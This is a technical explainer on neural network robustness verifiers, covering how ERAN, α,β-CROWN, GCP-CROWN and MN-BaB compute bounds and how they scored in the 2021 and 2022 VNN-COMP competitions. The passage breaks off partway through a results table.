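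ERAN scored lower than α,β-CROWN on nn4sys mostly because it was slower. ERAN solved 71 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 75, but ERAN was never the fastest tool, while α,β-CROWN was fastest on 73 instances. If every correct answer had earned 10 points with no speed bonus, ERAN would have scored 94.7% instead of 80.2%.

The cifar10-resnet benchmark's preliminary tests give a rough estimate of how many properties ERAN proved using the more precise methods it runs after DeepPoly. CROWN, whose bounds are mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly's, verified 26.88% of test images on the smaller network, where a PGD attack failed on 54.82%, so it verified about half of the images that resisted the attack. On the larger network, it verified about a third. The benchmark used 48 such images for the smaller network and 24 for the larger, so DeepPoly alone should prove about 32 of the 72 properties. ERAN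 proved 43, which suggests that the more precise methods added about 11.

The most surprising failure was on the eran benchmark, because ERAN's own team had proposed it. The team wanted to compare ReLU and sigmoid networks, and set a limit of five minutes per instance. ERAN proved 46 properties, close to VeriNet's 48 and Debona's 47, but α,β-CROWN proved 60.

### How well the team's explanations fit

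The ERAN team mentioned three handicaps: sound but slow arithmetic, a weak CPU alongside the GPU, and the use of the same series of methods for a whole benchmark. The competition did not test them separately, but the results show where each could have mattered.

ERAN did not use the GPU on ACAS Xu and eran, so slow GPU arithmetic cannot explain the 27 proofs missing there. The extra operations for sound rounding may still have slowed it on the CPU. On the other benchmarks, the GPU stage was probably too short for slow arithmetic to prevent many proofs. In Müller and colleagues' tests of GPUPoly on ten fully connected and convolutional networks, the longest median time was 0.27 seconds, including the protection against rounding errors. Even if 64-bit numbers made that 16 times longer, it would be only about four seconds, and most of the competition's time limits were several minutes. ERAN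 was also fastest or tied for fastest on 36 of its 43 proofs on cifar10-resnet. Sound arithmetic would slow a verifier more if it had to recompute its bounds for thousands of subproblems.

The PRIMA experiments give better evidence that the CPU held ERAN back. Müller and colleagues identified the CPU-based solver as the main bottleneck, since they had made the multi-neuron constraints quick to compute. They tested fully connected networks on a machine with 20 processor cores, while the competition's GPU machine had eight virtual processors. Even on the larger machine, PRIMA averaged 395 seconds per image on a ReLU network of the same shape as the one in the eran benchmark, with the same ε, while the competition allowed 300 seconds. It averaged 267 seconds on the corresponding sigmoid network.

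Those experiments also suggest that a faster CPU would not have closed the gap with α,β-CROWN. PRIMA proved robustness for 624 of 950 correctly classified images on the ReLU network and 73 of 99 on the sigmoid network. At those rates, ERAN would have proved about 50 of the benchmark's 72 properties. It proved 46, a difference small enough to be chance. If the team used similar settings in both cases, the weaker CPU and the time limit prevented only a few proofs on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN ran on the same type of machine and also used Gurobi on eran and mnistfc, yet it proved 14 more properties than ERAN on eran and 15 more on mnistfc.

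ERAN's use of a single series of methods plausibly explains its result on oval21. The benchmark's creators chose a different ε for each of the 30 instances, aiming for values where simple bounds fail to prove robustness and an attack also fails. They allowed 720 seconds per instance, so ERAN could have run out of methods with plenty of time left. The benchmark totals do not show how often this happened, because they count an early "unknown" and a timeout alike. ERAN did time out on the ACAS Xu instance that nnenum proved in 7.4 seconds, and a method needing more computation would not obviously have helped there.

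Another possible explanation is that ERAN lacked a branch-and-bound search designed for neural networks, which α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and OVAL all had. On oval21, α,β-CROWN and OVAL each proved 12 properties and VeriNet proved 11, while ERAN proved 6. VeriNet also proved more properties than ERAN on cifar10-resnet, 48 to 43, although it ran on the CPU machine. Its results suggest that branch and bound could help even without a GPU.

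But branch and bound did not guarantee a good result. Marabou and nnenum also split problems into cases, but proved only 4 and 2 properties, respectively, on oval21. On mnistfc, VeriNet proved 39 properties and OVAL 37, much closer to ERAN's 34 than to α,β-CROWN's 49. The quality of the bounds and the number of subproblems a verifier can process must also matter.

The ETH team's comparison of PRIMA with β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method behind α,β-CROWN, was also mixed. For a photograph classifier trained partly against attacks, PRIMA proved robustness on 57 of 100 images, taking 88 seconds per image, while β-CROWN proved it on 43, taking 220 seconds. For a larger classifier trained only against attacks, β-CROWN proved robustness on 46 images and PRIMA on 43, with β-CROWN slightly faster. Multi-neuron constraints could therefore match or beat branch and bound on some networks. Müller and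 colleagues considered the two approaches complementary and proposed combining multi-neuron constraints with β-CROWN's GPU-based solver as future work.

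## How α,β-CROWN works

ERAN mainly worked by making the constraints for one problem more precise. α,β-CROWN instead uses bounds that take less computation, and it can compute them for thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. The α and β in its name are two sets of numbers it adjusts to tighten these bounds. The α values are the slopes of the lines that bound unstable ReLUs from below, and the β values are weights on the conditions that splitting adds. The developers built the verifier in stages, starting with CROWN in 2018.

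### CROWN and the backward step

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) presents CROWN, a method for finding a distance within which no change to an input can alter the network's classification. CROWN handles ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan neurons and chooses the bounding lines for each neuron separately. On ReLU networks its bounds are equivalent to DeepPoly's, so α,β-CROWN and ERAN begin with the same calculation.

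CROWN works from the output back to the input. Suppose it has already shown that, everywhere in the input region,

f(x) ≥ Aₖyₖ + constant,

where yₖ lists the outputs of the k-th layer of ReLUs and Aₖ is a row of coefficients. Like DeepPoly, CROWN now replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. Stable neurons are already linear. The slopes of all these lines form a diagonal matrix Dₖ. Because the inputs of layer k are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, zₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ, the new coefficients are

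Aₖ₋₁ = AₖDₖWₖ.

The constant absorbs the biases bₖ and the intercepts of the upper lines. After the last step only the network's inputs remain, and f(x) ≥ A₀x + s for some number s. If every input can move by up to ε from its starting value in x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

A₀x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + s,

where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. CROWN also needs the limits l and u on every neuron's input. It gets them by treating each neuron as if it were the output and running the same backward calculation from there.

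For the small network f(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), A₀ is 1/2 − α and s is −1/2, so the formula gives

−1/2 − |1/2 − α|.

which is −1 for a slope of 0 or 1.

The direct term in f bypasses both neurons, much as connections bypass layers in a residual network. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library that can handle such connections. The library represents a network as a graph of operations, carries the coefficients backwards through each operation and adds them where paths meet. This works even for complicated architectures such as Transformers, so the developers do not have to derive new bounds by hand for each network.

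### α-CROWN and the choice of slopes

CROWN sets the slopes by a quick rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats them as variables instead, a method now called α-CROWN. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for better slopes without risking a false proof. It calculates how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. For f, five steps of 0.1 raise the bound from −1 at α = 0 to its maximum of −0.5 at α = 0.5.

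α-CROWN can calculate these changes, or gradients, with almost no extra effort because it runs on software designed for training neural networks. Xu and colleagues contrast this with GPUPoly, ERAN's GPU code. Its developers wrote it directly in Nvidia's CUDA language, which makes gradients much harder to obtain.

With fixed limits l and u for every neuron, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear-programming (LP) solver. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because the slopes in early layers also affect the limits of later neurons. Raising a later neuron's lower limit or reducing its upper limit brings its bounding lines closer to the ReLU. An LP solver has to treat the limits as constants, since the problem would not be linear if they varied.

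α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes separately for each subproblem in branch and bound. One split of f shows why this helps. If the first neuron is active, the direct x cancels against it, and

f(x) = x − x + ReLU(−x) ≥ −αx,

which is 0 for a slope of 0. If the first neuron is inactive,

f(x) = x + ReLU(−x) ≥ (1 − α)x,

which is 0 for a slope of 1. Both halves now have a lower bound of 0. A single slope for both halves would leave at least one of them with a bound of −0.5 or lower.

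Xu and colleagues tested how much each part of their method contributed. They used three photograph classifiers, Base, Wide and Deep, with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs each, and allowed one hour per property. The baseline, BaBSR, also uses branch and bound but gets its bounds from an LP solver. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Method | Base, easy properties | Base, hard properties | Wide | Deep |
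|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LP bounds | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| GPU batches, slopes set by rule | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, no batches | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes and GPU batches | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

While the bounds were loose, processing many subproblems together was consistently slightly slower than the LP baseline. Better slopes alone made the search 2 to 10 times faster, and batching gave a further speedup once those were in place. The full method was much faster than BaBSR even on one CPU core with no GPU, so the hardware explains only part of the improvement.

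### β-CROWN and the conditions from splits

α-CROWN had a gap that could prevent it from finishing a proof even after it had split every neuron. Xu and colleagues show this with a network that subtracts a ReLU from an identical one:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The output g is always 0, and the property to prove is that g is at least 0. Splitting both neurons gives four cases, including one in which the first is active and the second inactive. No input fits this case, because x would have to be both at least 0 and below 0. But α-CROWN uses a split only to fix the neuron's slope and then ignores the condition on x. With the first neuron equal to x and the second equal to 0, it minimises x over the whole interval and gets −1. No neurons are left to split, so the property remains unproved.

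An LP solver would keep the conditions and detect the contradiction, so Xu and colleagues called one when the search stalled, for example when the list of unsolved subproblems reached 12,000. This preserved completeness but brought back the slow step they had tried to avoid.

Wang and colleagues removed the need for the LP solver by including the conditions in the bound itself. Take the condition x ≥ 0 and any number β ≥ 0. Wherever the condition holds, βx is at least 0, so subtracting it cannot raise the result:

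x ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the interval from −1 to 1 is −|1 − β|. With β = 0, the condition has no effect and the bound is −1. With β = 1, the bound is 0, which proves the property in the impossible case above. A bad choice such as β = 3 gives −2, which is useless but still valid. In optimisation, β is called a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that lets a solver replace a constraint with an extra term.

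β-CROWN does this for every split neuron. It subtracts βz if the neuron is active in the subproblem and adds βz if it is inactive. The backward step becomes

Aₖ₋₁ = (AₖDₖ + βₖSₖ)Wₖ,

where βₖ is the row of multipliers for layer k, and Sₖ is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron made active, +1 for each made inactive and 0 for the rest. The lower bound for the subproblem is

max [A₀x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + s], over all slopes α between 0 and 1 and all β ≥ 0,

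where A₀ and s now depend on α and β. Setting every β to 0 gives the α-CROWN bound again. With fixed neuron limits, the best α and β give exactly the bound that an LP solver would find with the split conditions included.

The verifier does not have to reach the maximum, because every permitted α and β gives a sound bound. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues took 20 steps and then moved on. If the conditions clearly contradict each other, the bound can grow without limit. Suppose one neuron has input x − 0.5 and is active, while another has input x and is inactive. With the same multiplier for both, the extra terms are

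−β(x − 0.5) + βx = 0.5β,

so a large enough β lifts the bound above zero and closes the subproblem.

Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Once branch and bound has split every unstable neuron, the remaining problem is linear in the inputs, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes converges to its exact minimum.

### Thousands of subproblems at once

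All the subproblems of one instance share the same weights and differ only in the neurons' limits, the slopes and the multipliers. A GPU can therefore stack the coefficient rows of many subproblems into one large matrix and multiply it by Wₖ in a single operation. Wang and colleagues selected up to 1,024 subproblems at a time on Base, Wide and Deep, split each in two and bounded all the halves together. The LP solvers in earlier verifiers could not use a GPU in this way.

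β-CROWN also gives up some precision to process more subproblems. It computes the limits of all neurons once, at the start. After a split it updates only the limits of the split neurons, although recomputing the rest would tighten the bounds. Its developers found that a faster search helped more than tighter limits on most of their networks.

The main experiment used oval20, a set from the 2020 competition with 100 properties for each of the three photograph classifiers. Each property had a one-hour limit, and timeouts count as a full hour in the average times.

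| Method | Solved, of 300 | Base, average | Wide, average | Deep, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LP bounds | 176 | 2,368 s | 2,871 s | 2,751 s |
| α-CROWN | 273 | 695 s | 496 s | 106 s |
| ERAN, 2020 entry | 286 | 806 s | 632 s | 546 s |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR splitting rule | 291 | 226 s | 118 s | 6.1 s |
| β-CROWN, FSB splitting rule | 295 | 118 s | 78 s | 5.7 s |

The BaBSR rule quickly estimates the improvement from splitting each neuron and picks the neuron with the largest estimate. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses these estimates to make a shortlist, computes bounds for a trial split of each shortlisted neuron, and picks the one with the best result. On Base, FSB reduced the average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000.

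On Base, BaBSR with LP bounds examined about 0.4 subproblems per second, and β-CROWN with the same splitting rule examined about 2,250. But the figures come from different machines. Wang and colleagues used an Nvidia RTX 3090, a newer and faster card than the GTX 1080 Ti in the α-CROWN tests, and took the other methods' results from earlier publications. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference between α-CROWN and β-CROWN came from the multipliers. ERAN solved 13 more properties than α-CROWN without a GPU bounding method, although it took longer on average.

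β-CROWN can be stopped early and used as an incomplete verifier, because the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is still sound. Wang and colleagues compared this incomplete version with the multi-neuron constraints of PRIMA on 16 image classifiers. β-CROWN proved robustness for more images on 15 of them and tied on the last, where both methods reached the upper bound given by a PGD attack. In the ETH team's own comparison, PRIMA did much better on one photograph classifier, so the result probably depends on the choice of networks and settings. β-CROWN was the basis of the entry that won the award for the highest total score at VNN-COMP (2021).

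### Where a MILP solver still helps

One of β-CROWN's largest gains over PRIMA was on the digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. It proved robustness for 69.9% of images in an average of 102 seconds, while PRIMA proved it for 51%. But on this network β-CROWN also relied on Gurobi, which it ran on 16 CPU threads for up to 80% of its time budget to compute exact or nearly exact limits for some neurons before starting branch and bound.

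Using MILP to tighten the limits works well on small, fully connected networks because tighter limits improve the bounds of every subproblem. Wang and colleagues found it impractical on much larger networks.

A MILP solver can also do the whole proof. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Gurobi the neuron bounds from α-CROWN and had it solve the oval20 properties. It solved 297 of the 300, two more than β-CROWN, but took about three times as long on average on the Base and Wide networks and 13 times as long on Deep. On a larger photograph classifier trained to resist attacks, this approach proved robustness for only 27% of images, compared with 46.5% for β-CROWN.

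Gurobi examined far fewer subproblems than β-CROWN. Zhang and colleagues traced this to Gurobi's *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that a MILP solver derives before it starts splitting. With these constraints, Gurobi often proved a property with hardly any splits.

### Cutting planes in GCP-CROWN

A cutting plane, or cut, removes points that the relaxation allows but that no real input can produce. For the small network f, with neuron outputs y₁ and y₂, one such cut is

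y₁ − y₂ ≤ x.

It follows from the joint constraint that PRIMA finds for these neurons. The cut makes y₁ − y₂ − x zero or negative, so adding β times this quantity to f cannot raise it:

f(x) ≥ x − y₁ + y₂ + β(y₁ − y₂ − x).

With β = 1, all the terms on the right cancel and the bound is 0, so the property follows without a split. The multiplier works the same way as it does for a split condition.

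Zhang and colleagues' GCP-CROWN extends the backward step to any linear cut. A cut may combine the inputs and outputs of neurons in any layers, as well as the variables that a MILP uses to mark neurons as active or inactive. PRIMA's constraints cover neurons in the same layer, as do those that ETH's later verifier, MN-BaB, uses inside branch and bound.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial solver similar to Gurobi, because users cannot export cuts from Gurobi. CPLEX runs on the CPU with splitting switched off, while the GPU runs branch and bound. Whenever CPLEX finds new cuts, GCP-CROWN adds them to the remaining subproblems. If CPLEX finds none, GCP-CROWN behaves like β-CROWN, so a slow solver does not delay the GPU.

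Because of this arrangement, GCP-CROWN searches in a different order from most verifiers, which work on the subproblem with the worst bound first. When more than one batch is waiting, GCP-CROWN starts with the subproblems closest to a proof, since they need few cuts or none. It leaves the hardest ones until CPLEX has had time to produce stronger cuts.

GCP-CROWN solved all 300 oval20 properties, with average times of 4.1 seconds on Base, 3.0 on Wide and 3.9 on Deep. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds on Base, 29 times as long, but 108 of those seconds come from three of the 100 properties, on which it timed out after an hour. It averaged about 10 seconds on the properties it solved. The cuts therefore helped mainly on a few very hard properties. They also reduced the average number of subproblems on Base from 208,000 to about 2,600.

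Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on two benchmarks from the 2021 competition. The other six suited the method less well, for example because their networks had few inputs or were small enough for a MILP solver. The figures for ERAN and α,β-CROWN come from the published competition results.

| Method | oval21, proofs | oval21, average | cifar10-resnet, proofs | cifar10-resnet, average |
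|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN, 2021 entry | 6 | 234 s | 43 | 129 s |
| α,β-CROWN, 2021 entry | 11 | 395 s | 58 | 100 s |
| MILP solver with α-CROWN limits | 15 | 301 s | 46 | 125 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 23 | 145 s | 63 | 53 s |

Oval21 has 30 instances. An attack falsified the properties in three of them, so at most 27 can be true. The organisers' report lists 12 proofs for α,β-CROWN, while Zhang and colleagues list 11. For GCP-CROWN, their paper lists 23 proofs in the table but 22 in the text. The timeout rate they report, four instances in 30, fits 23.

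GCP-CROWN had an advantage in this comparison, since its developers ran it themselves after the 2021 instances were public. The 2022 competition was a fairer test because it used a new sample of 30 oval21 instances. The α,β-CROWN entry, which by then included GCP-CROWN, verified 25 of them.

ERAN's average time on oval21 also helps explain its low score there. Zhang and colleagues list 21 instances that it failed to settle. If it had used the full 720 seconds on each, its average would have been above 500 seconds, but it was 234. On many of them, ERAN must have run through its series of methods and stopped before the time limit. α,β-CROWN can use the remaining time because it keeps splitting.

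The cuts helped less on larger networks. On one small photograph classifier, they raised the share of images proven robust from 41.5% to 47.5%, against an upper bound of 53% found by an attack. On the larger classifier on which Gurobi had failed, the share rose only from 46.5% to 48.5%, against an upper bound of 65%, and the average time rose from 32 to 58 seconds.

### Cuts from solved subproblems

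BICCOS, the subject of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), takes its cuts from the search itself. When branch and bound proves a subproblem, it shows that no counterexample has that combination of neuron states. Suppose the property holds whenever neurons 3 and 8 are both active. In the MILP encoding, a₃ and a₈ equal 1 when these neurons are active, so any counterexample must satisfy

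a₃ + a₈ ≤ 1.

Unlike the cuts that CPLEX produces, this one may exclude real inputs. This is safe because the verifier has already proved the property for every input the cut excludes, and it is searching only for inputs that might violate the property.

A cut that lists every split leading to a solved subproblem adds little, because the search has already closed that part of the tree. A cut with fewer neurons is more useful because it can also tighten bounds in parts of the tree that the verifier has not yet reached. For example, if the subproblem also involved a split on neuron 5 but the proof works without it, the cut above applies in both states of neuron 5.

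The developers report that BICCOS outperforms many of the competition's tools and solves benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods. This is consistent with the weakness in GCP-CROWN's results, since GCP-CROWN needed an external solver to find the cuts by analysing the whole network.

### Splitting neurons that are not ReLUs

Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves two straight pieces, which removes its relaxation error. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no split point that does this. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduces GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to such functions by splitting a neuron's input range at points other than 0. GenBaB also covers operations with several inputs, such as the product of two neurons' outputs. The bounding step stays the same, and splitting starts only if the first bound fails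 to prove the property.

The square function shows how splitting a range can reduce error. If z lies between l and u, the straight line joining the ends of the curve is at most (u − l)²/4 above z². For z between 1 and 3, the largest error is 1. Splitting at 0 would not help, because 0 is outside the range. Splitting at 2 gives two pieces with a largest error of 0.25 each, and halving those pieces reduces it to about 0.06.

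The error shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. A property may need only a few splits if it holds by a wide margin, but a great many if it holds narrowly. α,β-CROWN can therefore use branch and bound on such networks, but without the guarantee it has for ReLU networks.

### Memory and time

The GPU's memory limits how many subproblems the verifier can bound together. On a card with 24 GB, Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 for small photograph classifiers, but only 10 for a larger convolutional network and 8 for a residual network. Batches that small lose much of the advantage of batching. The verifier also has to store every unsolved subproblem, and it stops if the list grows past a set length. In 2021 Wang and colleagues wrote that all branch-and-bound verifiers were limited to relatively small models, far smaller than the networks that classify full-sized photographs from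 the ImageNet dataset.

Faster hardware helps less than its speed suggests, because each split can double the number of subproblems. If every subproblem needed further splitting, a verifier that was 1,000 times faster could go only about ten splits deeper in the same time. Tighter bounds and better choices of which neuron to split can settle subproblems before they need many more splits. GCP-CROWN solved the five oval20 properties this way that β-CROWN had left unresolved after an hour.

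## MN-BaB's method and its second place in 2022

MN-BaB (Multi-Neuron Constraint Guided Branch-and-Bound) combines PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints with bounds like β-CROWN's, as the ERAN team had proposed for future work. ERAN passed the constraints to a solver on the CPU, but MN-BaB builds them into the bounds, which it computes on a GPU. It uses these bounds in a branch-and-bound search, so it can keep working until the time limit. Ferrari and colleagues wrote MN-BaB in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, which supplies the gradients that were hard to get from ERAN's CUDA code.

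### Multi-neuron constraints inside the bound

MN-BaB works backwards from the output, as CROWN and DeepPoly do. Suppose it has reached the k-th layer of ReLUs, with inputs zₖ and outputs yₖ, and has shown that f(x) ≥ Aₖyₖ + constant. PRIMA supplies a list of constraints on this layer, which have the form

Pₖyₖ + Qₖzₖ ≤ pₖ.

MN-BaB multiplies the left side minus the right by a row of weights γₖ, none of them negative, and adds the result to the bound. As with the β values, the bound stays sound whatever the weights are. The backward step becomes

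Aₖ₋₁ = ((Aₖ + γₖPₖ)Dₖ + γₖQₖ + βₖSₖ)Wₖ,

and the constant changes by −γₖpₖ, apart from the usual biases and intercepts. With every γ at 0, this is β-CROWN's step. The weights γ are Lagrange multipliers, and optimisers call a bound of this kind a *dual* bound. MN-BaB adjusts α, β and γ together by gradient ascent.

On the small network f, γ does what β did in the GCP-CROWN example, where a multiplier of 1 gave the exact lower bound of 0. Other values can also be good enough. With the best slopes, the lower bound is

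−|1 − γ|/2,

so any γ between 0.5 and 1.5 proves that f exceeds −0.25, and the verifier can stop well before it finds the best value.

Ferrari and colleagues point out that the method extends easily to constraints across layers, which GCP-CROWN's cuts can also be.

MN-BaB also uses the bound to search for a violation. Its final form is linear in the inputs, so it is lowest at one corner of the region, where each input has moved by ε in the direction that reduces the bound. MN-BaB runs this corner through the real network and stops if the output violates the property.

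### Choosing a neuron to split

The BaBSR and FSB rules estimate how much each split would improve the bound, but they ignore multi-neuron constraints. Ferrari and colleagues replaced them with *active constraint score* branching (ACS), which reads its scores from the multipliers. If a constraint's γ is above zero after optimisation, the constraint is helping to hold the bound up. The score of neuron j in layer k is

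|γₖPₖ|ⱼ + |γₖQₖ|ⱼ,

which measures how strongly the active constraints depend on that neuron's output and input. For example, a constraint whose left side is 2y₁ − y₂ − z₁, with a multiplier of 0.5, would by itself give neuron 1 a score of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and neuron 2 a score of 0.5. MN-BaB splits the neuron with the highest score, since this makes its ReLU exact and tightens all the constraints that involve it. The multipliers are already known, so the scores need no extra backward pass.

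A second rule, *cost-adjusted* branching, corrects for the price of each split. After a split, MN-BaB recomputes the limits of all neurons in later layers, whereas β-CROWN leaves them as they were. A split in an early layer therefore takes more work. MN-BaB estimates the number of operations as

cost of a split in layer k = Σ 2dᵢCᵢ, summed over the layers i after k,

where dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i, Cᵢ is the cost of working back from one of them to the input, and the 2 covers the upper and lower limits. It then divides each neuron's score by this cost. In a network with five equally wide layers and equal costs per backward step, a split in the first layer would cost 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 units, while one in the fourth would cost 5. The first-layer neuron would need a score 2.8 times as high to be chosen. The estimate covers only the next step and ignores the effect on later ones,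 but it works with any splitting rule.

Recomputing these limits also takes memory. On one residual network, Ferrari and colleagues could bound only four subproblems at a time after splits in the earliest layers, and 100 after splits in the last. β-CROWN used batches of thousands of subproblems on small networks that classify photographs.

### Tests on eight networks

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with ERAN, OVAL and β-CROWN on three digit classifiers and five photograph classifiers. They used an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti and 16 CPU cores. They tested the three residual networks on the first 100 test images and the other five networks on the first 1,000. The table gives the share of images each verifier proved robust and the average time. The attack limit is the share of images that an attack failed to make the network misclassify, so no verifier can exceed it.

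| Network | ReLUs | ε | Attack limit | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.12 | 73.2% | 73.2% (38 s) | 71.6% (46 s) | 70.3% (26 s) |
| Digits, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.30 | 78.6% | 78.6% (6 s) | 77.7% (78 s) | 77.2% (46 s) |
| Digits, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.18 | 37.3% | 0.5% (142 s) | none | 17.6% (91 s) |
| Photographs, ConvSmall | 4,852 | 2/255 | 48.1% | 47.2% (54 s) | 46.3% (18 s) | 45.8% (18 s) |
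| Photographs, ConvBig | 62,464 | 2/255 | 55.0% | 48.2% (128 s) | 50.3% (55 s) | 51.5% (37 s) |
| Photographs, ResNet6-A | 10,340 | 1/255 | 75% | 45% (115 s) | 52% (263 s) | 55% (171 s) |
| Photographs, ResNet6-B | 10,340 | 1/255 | 71% | 66% (49 s) | 67% (106 s) | 67% (38 s) |
| Photographs, ResNet8-A | 11,364 | 1/255 | 70% | 11% (363 s) | 18% (497 s) | 23% (371 s) |

The older ERAN did best on three of the first four networks and reached the attack limit on two of them, so no verifier could prove more on those two. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that these standard test networks were no longer useful for judging new verifiers, and trained the three residual networks as harder replacements. The new networks classify 79 to 84% of the photographs correctly, compared with 63% for the two older photograph classifiers.

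MN-BaB did best where MILP encodings no longer scaled. The reported gain of "up to 28%" is relative and matches the increase from 18 to 23 verified images on ResNet8-A. Each residual network was tested on only 100 images, so leads of three and five images are weak evidence that one verifier is better in general. On ResNet8-A, 47 of the 100 images were neither proved robust by MN-BaB nor misclassified under attack, so their robustness remained an open question.

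The β-CROWN figures on the convolutional networks come from its developers' tests on different hardware, so small differences in running time there mean little. Ferrari and colleagues could not find settings for OVAL or β-CROWN that fitted in memory on ConvSuper. MN-BaB reached 19.2% on ConvSuper with BaBSR's scores, slightly better than with its own rule.

### Fewer subproblems, slower bounds

To separate the effects of the constraints and the splitting rules, Ferrari and colleagues switched them on and off on two residual networks. The networks, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, have the same layout, but stronger adversarial training made B easier to verify. Each entry gives the number of images proved robust out of 100 and the average time.

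| Splitting rule | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | no | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| No splitting | yes | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| BaBSR | no | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| BaBSR, cost-adjusted | no | 46 (219 s) | 63 (65 s) |
| FSB | yes | 45 (240 s) | 64 (67 s) |
| BaBSR | yes | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| BaBSR, cost-adjusted | yes | 48 (203 s) | 65 (51 s) |
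| ACS | yes | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
| ACS, cost-adjusted | yes | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

Without splitting, the constraints added nine proofs on ResNet6-A but made the average run about 33 times as long. They save time overall only if they avoid enough splits. Ferrari and colleagues counted the subproblems needed to reach the same lower bound with and without the constraints, leaving out properties that needed no splits. The constraints cut the number by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on both networks. Replacing BaBSR with ACS cut it by another factor of 10 to 100, although BaBSR still needed fewer subproblems on about a quarter of the properties on ResNet6-A.

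The time saved was much smaller. With BaBSR, the constraints reduced the average time on ResNet6-A from 247 to 213 seconds. Timeouts explain part of this, because a property that neither version can prove takes the full ten minutes in both. But even on the hard properties, the version with neither constraints nor ACS took at most 33 times as long as the full version. The extra time needed to compute each bound therefore seems to have offset most of the saving from having fewer subproblems.

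The table also suggests that the constraints helped most by guiding the splits. They added only two proofs on each network with cost-adjusted BaBSR. Switching to ACS, which cannot work without the constraints, added seven more on ResNet6-A. Without its constraints, MN-BaB proved at most 46 images on ResNet6-A, six fewer than β-CROWN. Its basic branch and bound was weaker than β-CROWN's, so it relied on its new parts to make up the difference.

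Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation these constraints require. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint bounds for only some neurons, because computing them for all neurons adds significant overhead.

### The competition version

Mark Niklas Müller, Robin Staab, Timon Gehr, Claudio Ferrari and Martin Vechev entered MN-BaB in 2022. According to Müller and colleagues' report on that year's competition, MN-BaB ran its main bound propagation on the GPU and computed the multi-neuron constraints on the CPU, where it could also use a MILP solver to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. The team chose the machine with a 16 GB V100 graphics card, which had only eight virtual processors for this CPU work.

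MN-BaB's entry was in effect a collection of verifiers, because the team chose by hand between splitting neurons, splitting the input region and solving a full MILP. A given competition result may therefore not have depended on multi-neuron constraints, and the organisers' report does not list where MN-BaB used each mode.

### The 2022 ranking

In August, the organisers announced on the VNN-COMP (2022) page that α,β-CROWN had come first, MN-BaB second and VeriNet third. They counted 12 scored benchmarks but scored the two halves of one separately, so the maximum total was 1,300.

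| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Violations found | Benchmarks entered, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,274.9 | 723 | 227 | 13 |
| 2 | MN-BaB | 1,017.5 | 585 | 227 | 13 |
| 3 | VeriNet | 892.4 | 526 | 228 | 13 |
| 4 | nnenum | 534.0 | 319 | 196 | 9 |
| 5 | CGDTest | 408.4 | 304 | 101 | 12 |
| 6 | PeregriNN | 399.0 | 287 | 191 | 7 |
| 7 | Marabou | 372.2 | 302 | 148 | 6 |
| 8 | Debona | 222.9 | 203 | 138 | 5 |
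| 9 | FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 11 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 | VERAPAK | 98.2 | 111 | 6 | 3 |
| 11 | AVeriNN | 29.1 | 92 | 8 | 1 |

CGDTest, a testing tool from the University of Waterloo, searches for violations by gradient descent. It often reported that a property held when other tools had found a violation, so its 304 "proofs" are not reliable.

MN-BaB found the same number of violations as α,β-CROWN but 138 fewer proofs. The next table shows where those proofs were missing. Its two answer columns count proofs and violations together.

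| Benchmark | Task | MN-BaB's answers | α,β-CROWN's answers | MN-BaB's score | α,β-CROWN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI ResNet B | photographs, residual | 27 + 11 | 28 + 11 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RL benchmarks | small control networks | 193 + 103 | 193 + 103 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Collins RUL CNN | remaining life of aircraft parts | 16 + 44 | 15 + 45 | 98.3% | 84.2% |
| SRI ResNet A | photographs, residual | 18 + 12 | 20 + 12 | 96.3% | 100.0% |
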